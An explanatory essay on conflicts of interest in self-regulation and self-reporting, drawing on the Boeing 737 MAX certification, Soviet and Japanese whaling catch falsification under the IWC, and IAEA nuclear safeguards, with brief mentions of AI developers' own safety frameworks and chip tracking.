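# Conflicts of interest when regulated parties write and report on their own compliance standards

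## How one party comes to write, apply and report on its own rules

A conflict of interest exists when someone's duty to judge or report accurately competes with a stake in the result. In regulation, it arises when a company or government that must follow a rule also helps write it, measures its own compliance, or supplies the reports others use to judge that compliance. Such arrangements are common. Aircraft makers certify parts of their own designs, states declare their own nuclear material and greenhouse gas emissions, large banks calculate how much capital they need, and AI developers write the safety frameworks that they apply to their own models. Regulators usually accept the conflict because the regulated party knows the activity best.

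The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017 as a new version of a design half a century old. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Two official inquiries examined how the aircraft had been certified. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team the FAA convened from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the results of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the second report, and its tone is harsher, but it draws on an estimated 600,000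 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for an aircraft certificate to a qualified private party. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the agency gave Boeing this authority over parts of the 737 MAX project. Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, exercised it by deciding on the FAA's behalf whether a design met the agency's requirements. An FAA office responsible for Boeing supervised them and made the findings that the agency had not delegated. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, that office delegated a high percentage of the approvals and findings on the 737 MAX.

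The inquiries concentrated on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the new model's larger engines and their position on the wing made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

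Boeing staff had known of weaknesses in MCAS for years. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

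In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Committee staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In June 2016 an authorised representative warned colleagues about the effect of faulty sensor readings on MCAS, but they discounted the warning and it never reached the FAA.

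Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines gave it a large financial stake in how the FAA ruled on pilot training. If the agency required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the older 737, Boeing owed Southwest a discount of at least $1 million on every 737 MAX it delivered. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and nearly $400 million if Southwest used every option. The authorised representatives worked at Boeing, where 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 internal survey perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

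### Four functions and three ways to fail

Regulation involves four functions: writing and amending the rule, carrying out the regulated activity, measuring it, and judging whether the party kept the rule. Boeing designed and built the 737 MAX, ran the tests and hazard assessments, and supplied the employees who made many of the judgements. It also influenced which rules it had to meet. An applicant that modifies an existing design may propose to meet certain older requirements in place of current ones. Boeing obtained such an exception for the aircraft's crew alerting system after arguing that a modern system would be impractical and expensive.

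When one party holds several of these functions, three different things can go wrong, and the 737 MAX had all of them.

When a rule is weak, a party can comply honestly and the harm can still happen. The regulation on modified designs required a fresh assessment of the areas that a change affected, but not an analysis of every interaction across the whole aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it dealt poorly with cumulative changes and human factors. Boeing also had no legal duty to disclose the ten-second simulator test. Boeing and the FAA both later suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. If it did, the regulations were seriously inadequate.

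A rule can be adequate while the report on compliance with it is false or omits something material. In August 2017 Boeing found that a standard cockpit alert, which was meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the fleet. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, the company had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect. Some whaling fleets went further and falsified their catch reports.

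Whoever judges compliance can know the facts and still be lenient. FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA confirmed that the sensor alert had to work on every 737 MAX. Yet by September 2020, as far as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could tell, the agency had not acted against Boeing for delivering aircraft without a working alert.

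These problems need different remedies, because stricter rules do little to prevent false reports, and even perfect data will do little to correct an assessor who wants to find compliance.

### Why regulators let companies write rules

The usual argument for letting companies write and apply their own rules is expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, which gives them access to specialists they would not otherwise have, and held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays engaged. The safety record gives this some support, since US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident over the decade or so before the review. A related argument is that a company can revise an internal standard faster than an agency can amend a regulation, and the review found FAA guidance that had fallen behind the technology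 it governed. The last argument is that people tend to follow rules they helped make and consider sensible.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built these arguments into a scheme they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. A compliance unit inside the company monitors conduct, and the state punishes breaches of the company's rules as it would breaches of public law. If management overrules the compliance unit, the unit's head has a legal duty to tell the regulator. The authorised representatives at Boeing resembled such a unit in most respects, but reporting to the regulator failed in practice. They raised concerns with colleagues, who dismissed them, and no one told the FAA. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that companies might write rules that evade the spirit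 of the law, and that internal compliance groups might lack real independence.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines when it makes sense to have companies plan their own controls. A regulator can prescribe a technology, prescribe a result, or require companies to identify their own hazards, adopt controls and document both. Prescribing a technology works when companies are alike, and prescribing a result works when the regulator can measure it. Requiring a plan suits cases where companies differ widely and results are hard to observe, as with contamination in food processing. But the difficulty of measuring results also makes it hard for an outsider to tell a good plan from one that merely suits the company.

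### Regulatory capture

The case against self-regulation starts from the same imbalance of knowledge and interest. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry with a lot at stake in a rule will organise to influence it, while most members of the public will not, because each loses only a little. Part of his evidence came from the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers relied on trucks and lower where trucks competed with railways over short distances.

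Regulatory capture occurs when rules or enforcement are shaped to serve the regulated party instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because an agency that depends on a company for information may come to see problems as the company does.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure applied the term to the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Its staff cited the overruled specialists and a draft survey of FAA safety employees, in which 43 percent of respondents thought that the agency delegated too much to industry and 49 percent expected that safety concerns would go unaddressed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more emphasis on capacity and communication. It reported that the office supervising Boeing had too few specialists, that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to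 assess Boeing's proposals independently. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Hiring engineers helps an agency that cannot follow what the company is doing, but it helps much less if managers then overrule them. The 787 episode suggests that a shortage of staff was not the only problem.

### When it pays to break a rule, and when to admit it

Economists since Gary Becker, who published the standard treatment in 1968, have modelled the decision to break a rule as a comparison of gain and expected penalty. Let *g* be what the party gains from the breach, *p* the chance that the authority detects it, and *F* the penalty, which may include lost business as well as fines. A party that cares only about its average return breaks the rule when

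*g* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose that *g* is 40 and *F* is 100. If *p* is 0.2, the expected penalty is 20, and the party gains 20 on average by breaking the rule. If *p* rises to 0.5, the expected penalty is 50. Breaking the rule would then lose the party 10 on average, so it complies.

Self-reporting means that the regulated party supplies the data on which its compliance is judged, and it adds a further decision. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extended the model to parties that can turn themselves in. Let *R* be the penalty for a party that admits its breach. Having broken the rule, it will report truthfully if

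*R* ≤ *p* × *F*,

that is, if confession costs no more than the gamble of silence. With *F* at 100, a party will accept a penalty of up to 20 for confessing when *p* is 0.2, and up to 50 when *p* is 0.5. An authority that sets *R* at or just below *p* × *F* gives up almost nothing in deterrence, because anyone contemplating a breach still expects to pay about the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell identified two benefits: the authority need not spend money detecting those who come forward, and those who come forward exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

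In the condition, *p* is the chance that the authority discovers a breach the party has kept quiet about, so it depends on sources other than the party's own report. If the authority has no other source, *p* is zero, and the party will admit a breach only if it loses nothing by doing so. Self-reporting can make detection cheaper, but the authority still needs its own way of finding breaches.

Individuals faced similar incentives. An authorised representative who took a concern to the FAA risked immediate trouble with their employer, while one who stayed silent risked blame only if something went wrong and an investigator traced it back to them. The survey answers about pressure are what one would expect given these incentives.

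### Moving the threshold

Both conditions assume that the rule is fixed. Suppose the party can get the threshold changed, at a cost *c* in lobbying, drafting or argument, so that the conduct it wants becomes lawful. It then keeps the whole gain of 40 and pays only *c*. It can report its conduct honestly, and even an inspector who sees everything will find no breach, so neither the chance of detection nor the size of *F* matters any longer.

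Stricter enforcement makes changing the rule more attractive. When *p* is 0.2, breaking the rule yields 20 on average, so changing it is better only if *c* is below 20. When *p* is 0.5, the party's best alternative is to comply and gain nothing, so it would spend up to 40 on a change. If an authority doubles its inspections but leaves the drafting to the regulated party, the party may therefore put its effort into the drafting. Boeing's conduct over pilot training fits this pattern. There was no simulator requirement for Boeing to break. The company wanted to keep the FAA from ever imposing one, and presenting MCAS as part of an existing system served that aim.

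### Checks on self-reporting

Most of the available checks raise *p* through verification, which means testing a party's declaration (its formal statement of what it holds, emits, catches or has tested) against evidence that does not come only from that party. In an inspection, officials visit the site and compare what they find with what the party declared. Independent measurement produces a reading that the reporting party can neither alter nor withhold. In peer review, other parties to the agreement, or experts they nominate, question each report. An outside auditor checks a company's claims against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Whistleblowers are insiders who take information out of the organisation, and one gave the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure Boeing's survey on undue pressure. A fixed floor, which is a minimum requirement that the regulated party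 cannot amend, instead limits how far the threshold can move.

### Who does the monitoring in treaties

Someone has to pay for compliance checks, and no standing police force does so between sovereign states. The amount of checking varies enormously between treaties, which Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, attributed to two conditions.

One condition is whether governments want to protect the victims of a breach. They do when the victims are the states themselves, as with a neighbour's secret weapons programme. A government that mistreats its own citizens has strong reasons not to protect them. When the victims are private parties in other countries, their governments' willingness to protect them depends on their political influence at home, and producers generally get more protection than consumers.

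The other condition is whether the victims can easily detect the breach, which requires them to notice the effect and tell who caused it. A prisoner can do both. Fishermen may see that a stock has shrunk without knowing which fleet overfished, and nobody feels the ozone layer thinning. Combining the two conditions gives four arrangements.

| | Victims can detect a breach cheaply | Victims cannot |
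|---|---|---|
| **Governments want to protect the victims** | Victims detect and their governments complain (world trade rules) | The treaty body monitors for itself (nuclear non-proliferation, International Monetary Fund lending) |
| **Governments do not, or only partly** | Victims detect and campaign groups publicise (human rights) | Campaign groups do most of both (many environmental treaties) |

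On this account, treaty bodies do their own monitoring only when states care about the result and have no cheaper source of information. Governments that lend through the International Monetary Fund have money at risk but cannot easily see whether a borrower is keeping to its programme, so they pay for staff to visit and review the borrower. The trade body has little need for inspectors because an exporter that runs into an illegal barrier notices at once and knows which government imposed it. The exporter takes the evidence to its own government, which decides whether to bring a formal case.

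In the cases in the bottom row of the table, states mostly agree to report on themselves, but they often file late or not at all. Dai cites a 1992 United Nations survey which found that nearly all of the 164 parties to the major human rights conventions were behind on at least one report. A US government review of seven environmental treaties found that only 13 of 57 parties had filed any report in 1990. Campaign groups supply some of the missing information, but they choose their targets and often care more about political effect than about giving a complete account.

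The theory predicts which arrangement states will be willing to sustain, and Dai says explicitly that this may not be the one that catches the most breaches. The evidence is a set of short illustrations chosen for range, which make the pattern plausible but don't really test it. Nuclear-style inspections depend on states that want to know whether the rules are being followed, so copying them into another field may not work if that interest is missing.

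Self-reports also improve when the people affected have a formal chance to contradict them. When Japan submitted its first report to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1980, the committee found it vague and general. Before the second, in 1987, twelve Japanese campaign groups obtained copies forty days ahead and published their own reports. The International Labour Organization gives workers and employers a permanent chance to contradict governments by seating all three on the committee of its annual conference. Up to the time of Dai's study, the organization had received more than 80 percent of the reports due in every year except those of the Second World War.

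## Whaling: catch reports under the International Whaling Commission

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) relied on whaling states to report their own catches, and it gave nobody a formal way to contradict them. Fifteen governments signed its founding treaty, the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, in December 1946. The treaty's stated purpose was to conserve whale stocks so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. From 1948, the Soviet Union, an IWC member, ran a secret campaign of illegal whaling for three decades. Japanese fleets very probably falsified their reports as well.

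### Rules that whaling states could refuse

Member governments met every year from 1949 and voted on the rules. They set a total catch for the Antarctic, fixed seasons and closed areas, protected some species outright and set minimum lengths for others. They also banned the killing of calves and nursing females. Each government was responsible for enforcing the rules and had to place a national inspector on every factory ship, the large vessel where crews cut up whales caught by smaller boats. Each government sent the species, sex, length and position of its catches to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics and reported its own whalers' infractions. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) explains that the convention had no procedure for reporting infractions by another country's whalers.

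A government could exempt itself from an IWC decision, with almost no consequences, by objecting within 90 days. Seven governments did this in the mid-1950s when the IWC tried to lower the Antarctic catch limit. The Soviet Union later objected to reductions in catch limits, the protection of blue whales and the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling.

The Antarctic limit was a single number for several species, counted in blue whale units. Whaling nations had introduced the unit in 1931 to hold down the production of oil, and its ratios reflected how much oil each species yielded:

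1 blue whale = 2 fin whales = 2.5 humpbacks = 6 sei whales.

A limit of 15,000 units therefore allowed 15,000 blue whales, 30,000 fin whales, 90,000 sei whales or any equivalent mixture. A unit produced about the same amount of oil whichever species filled it, but a crew had to find and chase six sei whales to fill one, compared with a single blue whale. The convention also prohibited the IWC from dividing the total among countries, so fleets raced each other for it, and the largest whales were the quickest way to fill a unit. Scarcity gave blue whales little protection, because a fleet could stay in business by catching fin whales and still kill any blue whale it met.

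Governments began to discuss separate limits for each species in 1956, and Norway and the Netherlands opposed them. The IWC adopted separate limits for the North Pacific in 1971 and for the Antarctic in 1972. Sidney Holt, one of three scientists who made the IWC's first formal stock assessments, said that by then there were "hardly any 'BWUs' left in the ocean".

The total catch limit was also too high, so whale stocks would have declined even if every fleet had reported honestly. In 1958 the IWC's scientists suggested 10,000 units, while governments were negotiating over 15,000. The limit did not fall to 9,000 units until 1963–64, after the first formal assessments, and it fell to 4,500 two years later.

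### What Soviet fleets killed and what they reported

Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales worldwide, 178,726 of which were never reported to the IWC. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported 185,778 whales and killed at least 338,336. The North Pacific total is less certain. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013) puts it at 195,783, which includes an estimate for sperm whales in years without true records.

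The gap varied greatly by species, as the Antarctic figures for 1946 to 1986 show.

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Soviet fleets reported more fin whales than they killed. Fin whales were mostly legal to catch, so the invented ones could account for oil and meat from protected species. The worldwide figure of 178,726 is the number of whales killed minus the number reported. Each invented whale cancels out an unreported one, so the figure understates the number of false entries.

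Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because there were too few whales left to hunt. Soviet whalers also probably killed most of the remaining right whales in the eastern North Pacific, where a 2011 estimate put the population at about 30.

False reports also led the IWC to write a worse rule. In 1970–71, according to the Alaska Fisheries Science Center (2014), a US government laboratory, Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed more than 9,000 female sperm whales and reported fewer than 1,800. They killed 5,700 males and reported 12,300. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males. To shift the catch toward females, which are smaller, it lowered the minimum length for sperm whales from 11.6 to 9.2 metres in 1972, although Soviet whalers had already depleted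 the females.

### Plan targets and the inspectors on board

Soviet whaling was a state industry, and fleets had to meet production targets. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reconstructs the system from declassified reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. Workers earned a bonus of 25 percent of their salary for meeting the target and 60 percent for exceeding it by a fifth. Planners often made one year's output the next year's target. They measured output by the weight of the whales caught, so a carcass that rotted before processing still counted. Biologists on the ships warned that stocks were collapsing, but planners usually ignored them.

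As the whales they could legally catch became scarce, fleets could not meet their targets without breaking the rules. In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet in the North Pacific took 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them in violation of IWC regulations, and still missed its target.

The ministry that ran the whaling fleets appointed and paid the national inspectors. Inspectors received every type of production bonus, including some that the scientists on board did not get. They had to live for seven or eight months among crews whose pay depended on large catches. The inspectors of the *Dalniy Vostok* described their main task in 1967 as helping to fulfil the state plan and reducing violations of the whaling rules. In the same report, they acknowledged that the fleet would have missed the yearly target if it had obeyed the rules.

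Some inspectors tried to stop illegal catches. In September 1968 one cabled Moscow that the *Vladivostok* fleet was killing bowhead whales, a protected species. The captain carried on for two weeks before the ministry ordered him to stop. The inspector's report listed 869 illegal whales for the season but only 91 fines. Twenty-one men paid a total of 1,540 roubles, an average of about 73 each. The average salary in one fleet a few years earlier was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses, so the fines averaged about 2 percent of a year's salary, far less than the bonus for meeting the plan.

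The ministry sent conflicting orders. In 1968 the *Dalniy Vostok* received two telegrams at the same time. In one, a deputy minister objected to the killing of undersized sperm whales. In the other, the ministry suggested adding 12,000 tons to the fleet's target. The inspectors threatened the captains with penalties, and for three days the catch fell to zero. But the fleet went on killing undersized whales and nursing females that season, and the inspectors wrote that no fine or reprimand could prevent it while the target remained in place.

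Inspectors also helped produce the false figures. The crew recorded each whale, usually accurately, on a form called a whale passport. An inspector and an officer known as the Engineer of Whaling then edited the catch data. They deleted protected species or entered them as legal ones, and removed calves, nursing females and most undersized whales. They left in a few infractions to make the record look realistic. The ministry probably combined the reports from all the fleets before submitting them, since the totals had to stay within the Soviet quota.

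### Suspicion abroad and the survival of the true records

Other governments had reason to be suspicious. Scientists tracked whales by firing numbered tags into them, and Soviet fleets returned two tags from humpbacks, claiming they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. Holt and his two colleagues noticed that the catch for a given amount of hunting was falling in every country's figures except the Soviet Union's, and they left most of the Soviet data out of their assessment.

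Norwegian whaling companies and officials discussed suspected Soviet breaches of the catch limits in 1960. The Soviet delegation had supported lower limits during the 1950s, and some of the Norwegians suspected it did so because the limits restricted only the Soviet Union's competitors. They did not raise the charge at the IWC because they feared the Soviet Union would withdraw. The risk of detection did little to deter breaches if the states that suspected them would not act, and the Soviet government had no reason to confess.

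The proof came from the Soviet Union's own records. The ministry and its research institutes needed accurate data, so they secretly kept the true figures. The Soviet whale biologist Alfred Berzin wrote in *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir dated 1994, that officials sealed the scientists' annual reports and put them in special storage. The rules also required the institutes to destroy the whale passports after a few months. Dmitriy Tormosov, who had worked as a biologist and an inspector, secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, mostly from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet, because he thought it wrong to waste original data.

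In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists about the illegal catches. Tormosov and other former Soviet biologists then helped replace the false figures with true ones. Insiders had preserved the evidence for decades but could publish it only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Testing Japan's sperm whale lengths

Tormosov's records also made it possible to check Japan's reports. Until 1972 whalers could not legally take a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared the true lengths from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* with the lengths Japan had reported to the IWC for the Southern Hemisphere.

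| Female sperm whales | Total | 11.6 m or longer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet fleet, 1960–71 | 5,536 | 153 | 2.8% |
| Japan, 1960–71 | 5,799 | 5,686 | 98.1% |
| Soviet fleet, 1972–75 | 4,153 | 171 | 4.1% |
| Japan, 1972–79 | 1,665 | 152 | 9.1% |

Japanese and Soviet whalers caught nearly all their females north of 50 degrees south, in overlapping grounds and seasons. Soviet whalers had no reason to avoid large females, because heavier whales counted for more towards the plan. If 2.8 percent of the females in those waters were of legal length, Japanese gunners would have had to pass over about 200,000 undersized ones to find 5,686 they could take, judging length from a moving boat almost without error.

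The distribution of the lengths is even harder to explain innocently. Japan reported 88.5 percent of its females (5,133 whales) as between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. Natural variation does not put that much of a catch within half a metre just above a legal limit. Whalers called adding to a reported length "stretching", and occasional stretching could hide a gunner's honest mistake. But Clapham and Ivashchenko concluded that these figures reflected deliberate and extensive illegal catches. They found a similar pattern among males, 99.6 percent of which Japan reported as legal, compared with 75.3 percent in the true Soviet data.

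The fall in Japan's share of long females after 1972 is weaker evidence of misreporting than the cluster of lengths. International observers boarded the factory ships that year, but the IWC also lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres. An honest fleet that had previously avoided small females could now take them legally, so its share of long ones would have fallen too. The new limit also removed the reason to report a 10-metre whale as 11.6 metres. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the observers.

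The study is also limited because it compares a single Soviet fleet with all of Japan's fleets and does not adjust for the number of catcher boats. Clapham and Ivashchenko could not explain why Japan still reported proportionally more long females than the Soviet fleet after 1972, or tell whether Japan had also misreported the number or sex of its whales. These limits do not come close to explaining the gap between 2.8 and 98.1 percent.

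Japanese scientists have questioned some of the Soviet catch data, arguing that crews could not have processed so many whales in the time available. Ivashchenko and colleagues reply that Soviet crews often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest away. The dispute is about how many whales the Soviet fleets killed, and it does not explain the whale lengths that Japan reported.

Other evidence also suggests that Japanese whalers falsified catch reports. *What's the catch?* (2015) found that Japanese fleets reported 1,525 of 1,568 female sperm whales as legal in the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969. From 1999, the Japanese scientist Toshio Kasuya and a former whaling station manager described routine falsification at Japan's shore stations.

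In 1964 the IWC's Scientific Committee pointed out that whalers were reporting implausible numbers of whales at or just above the minimum length, especially sperm whales. A year later the commission acknowledged "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the limit on a large scale, but it did not name a country or take any action.

### Seventeen years to put observers on the ships

In the mid-1950s, Norway proposed an International Observer Scheme that would place foreign observers on factory ships. The Soviet government knew that this would reduce its catch. In a secret report on the 1961–62 season, fleet scientists wrote that 60 percent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules, and that international inspection would end those catches.

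Soviet delegates rarely opposed the observer scheme outright. They refused to discuss it while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention. When those countries returned, the delegates wanted to wait until all five Antarctic whaling nations had ratified an agreement outside the IWC on sharing the catch. The Soviet commissioner also asked that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries. Nuclear safeguards give states a milder form of control over who inspects them, by letting them refuse individual inspectors. The IWC agreed draft rules in 1963, but the Soviet Union then insisted on renegotiating its share of the catch. Japan refused because it had bought other countries' fleets to enlarge its own share. The observer agreement expired in 1966 without an observer boarding a ship under it. Members accepted a new scheme in 1971, which began in 1972.

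The 1963 text entitled observers to watch operations freely and examine all records immediately. But the scheme as adopted put Japanese observers on Soviet ships and Soviet observers on Japanese ships. The Japanese observers came from the whaling industry, and Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleets. Some of these observers had an interest in letting illegal catches pass.

Other observers were easy to mislead. A crew could butcher a whale in about half an hour, and officers sometimes invited the observer into a cabin for food and vodka while an illegally caught whale came aboard. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet fleets illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. The former Soviet biologist Yuri Mikhalev and two colleagues showed in 2009 that the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet had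 also kept falsifying its minke catches. Its crew would kill three small whales and report two larger ones, so the weight still matched the plan. Crews called the unreported animals "green whales".

Large-scale illegal whaling by Soviet fleets stopped when the observer scheme began. Shrinking whale stocks and legal quotas also contributed, as did the Soviet Union's retirement of its fleets, which began soon afterward. A crew could still hide a whale by inviting the observer to dinner, but doing this thousands of times would be much harder than deleting entries in an office. The scheme seems to have reduced the scale of fraud and made it more laborious, and it would probably have achieved more if the observers had come from countries with no whaling industry.

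### Reporting and inspection since the moratorium

In 1982 the IWC voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Norway hunts commercially under its objection to the moratorium, and Japan left the commission in 2019. The IWC still learns of infractions through the government whose whalers committed them, and only that government can punish them. Ivashchenko and Clapham judged in 2014 that inspection had barely changed in forty years.

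Members spent years negotiating a Revised Management Scheme, a set of controls and inspection procedures for any return to commercial whaling. They disagreed about, among other things, checks on whale meat on sale. Norway and Japan keep registers of DNA samples from whales that their whalers have killed legally. If meat in a shop matches none of the samples, it may come from a whale that nobody declared. This could give outsiders evidence that a fleet cannot alter at sea, but only if they can test the meat and compare it with the register. Both governments refused independent oversight of their registers and sampling, and argued that markets lay outside the IWC's jurisdiction.

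The two sides blamed each other for the failure of the talks. In a 2006 article, the Japanese fisheries official Joji Morishita called existing oversight adequate and accused anti-whaling governments of delaying tactics. Clapham and other scientists replied that the whaling nations had caused much of the delay by resisting transparent monitoring. Ivashchenko and Clapham side with the critics, and the International Fund for Animal Welfare, which campaigns against whaling, helped pay for their 2014 study. Both accusations are plausible, because whaling states had reason to avoid checks that might expose illegal catches, and governments opposed to all commercial whaling had reason not to complete a scheme that would make it easier to lift the moratorium. Genetic surveys of shops in Japan and South Korea, which do not depend on whalers' reports, have found meat from illegally taken species.

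## Nuclear safeguards: checking what states declare

While whaling governments were still arguing over foreign observers, many of them agreed to admit foreign inspectors to their nuclear plants. These inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which carries out safeguards, the procedures for verifying that a state has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Member states fund the work jointly, so an inspector's pay, unlike a Soviet whaling inspector's, does not depend on the party being inspected.

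The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and obliges all other parties to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. According to Dai, nuclear safeguards are one of the fields in which states are willing to pay a treaty body to do its own monitoring.

### How the states to be inspected shaped the rules

The treaty left the details of inspection open, and most of the governments concerned thought the IAEA's existing system was too loosely defined. The agency invited all its members to a Safeguards Committee, which met from June 1970 to March 1971 and wrote a model agreement. The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, and still bases its agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states on it. Many of the states that would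 be inspected therefore helped write the terms.

Countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, feared that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and objected that competitors in the nuclear-armed states would not face the same inspections. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a history by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, records that Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear-weapon states opposed this one-sided obligation in 1967. In 1977, the United States signed an agreement to accept safeguards on civil facilities of its own.

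The committee combined a broad obligation on states with limited access for inspectors. Earlier agreements had covered only particular facilities or materials. Under the new model, a state accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities. But the IAEA later described the system as relying on verification at "certain strategic points", where inspectors can measure material or watch it pass. The agency and the state agree on these points for each facility, and routine inspections are limited to them and the relevant records.

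The model also limits how much routine inspection a state must accept. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √*E* inspector-days, where *E* is the larger of its stock and its annual throughput in kilograms. At 8,000 kilograms a year, the maximum is about 2,700 inspector-days, enough for seven inspectors on site every day. The cap was fairly generous for large plants. The restriction to strategic points weakened inspections more, because it discouraged inspectors from looking elsewhere.

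### From declaration to material balance

A state first gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility, and inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches. The facility is then treated as one or more "material balance areas", and the operator measures all nuclear material entering or leaving each area. The operator keeps accounts, and a national authority reports each change to the IAEA. The operator also takes stock of all nuclear material physically present, typically once a year.

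Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports and then check the material itself. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. They usually check a random selection. If a state has emptied *d* of the *N* containers in a store and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance that they miss every empty one is roughly

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*.

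Suppose a store holds 400 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kilograms must empty four, and inspectors need to check about 175 containers to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. If each container holds half a kilogram, the state must empty 16, and 54 checks are enough.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors seal containers and doors, and the agency can later check the seals for tampering or substitution. Cameras record places such as the ponds that hold spent reactor fuel. These measures preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, its grounds for believing that material it has already measured is still in place. If a seal is broken or a camera stops recording, inspectors have to measure the material again, although neither event proves theft.

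At the end of each period, the agency calculates the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 590 has 10 kilograms unaccounted for. This figure is rarely zero, even when the operator is honest, because instruments are imprecise and material collects in pipes and filters. Some proposals for AI agreements would track specialised chips in a similar way, though chips can be counted individually rather than measured.

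### What a 1 percent error can hide

The agency judges the size of a discrepancy against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for manufacturing losses, but they are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

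Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. A 1 percent measurement error on that amount would be 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity.

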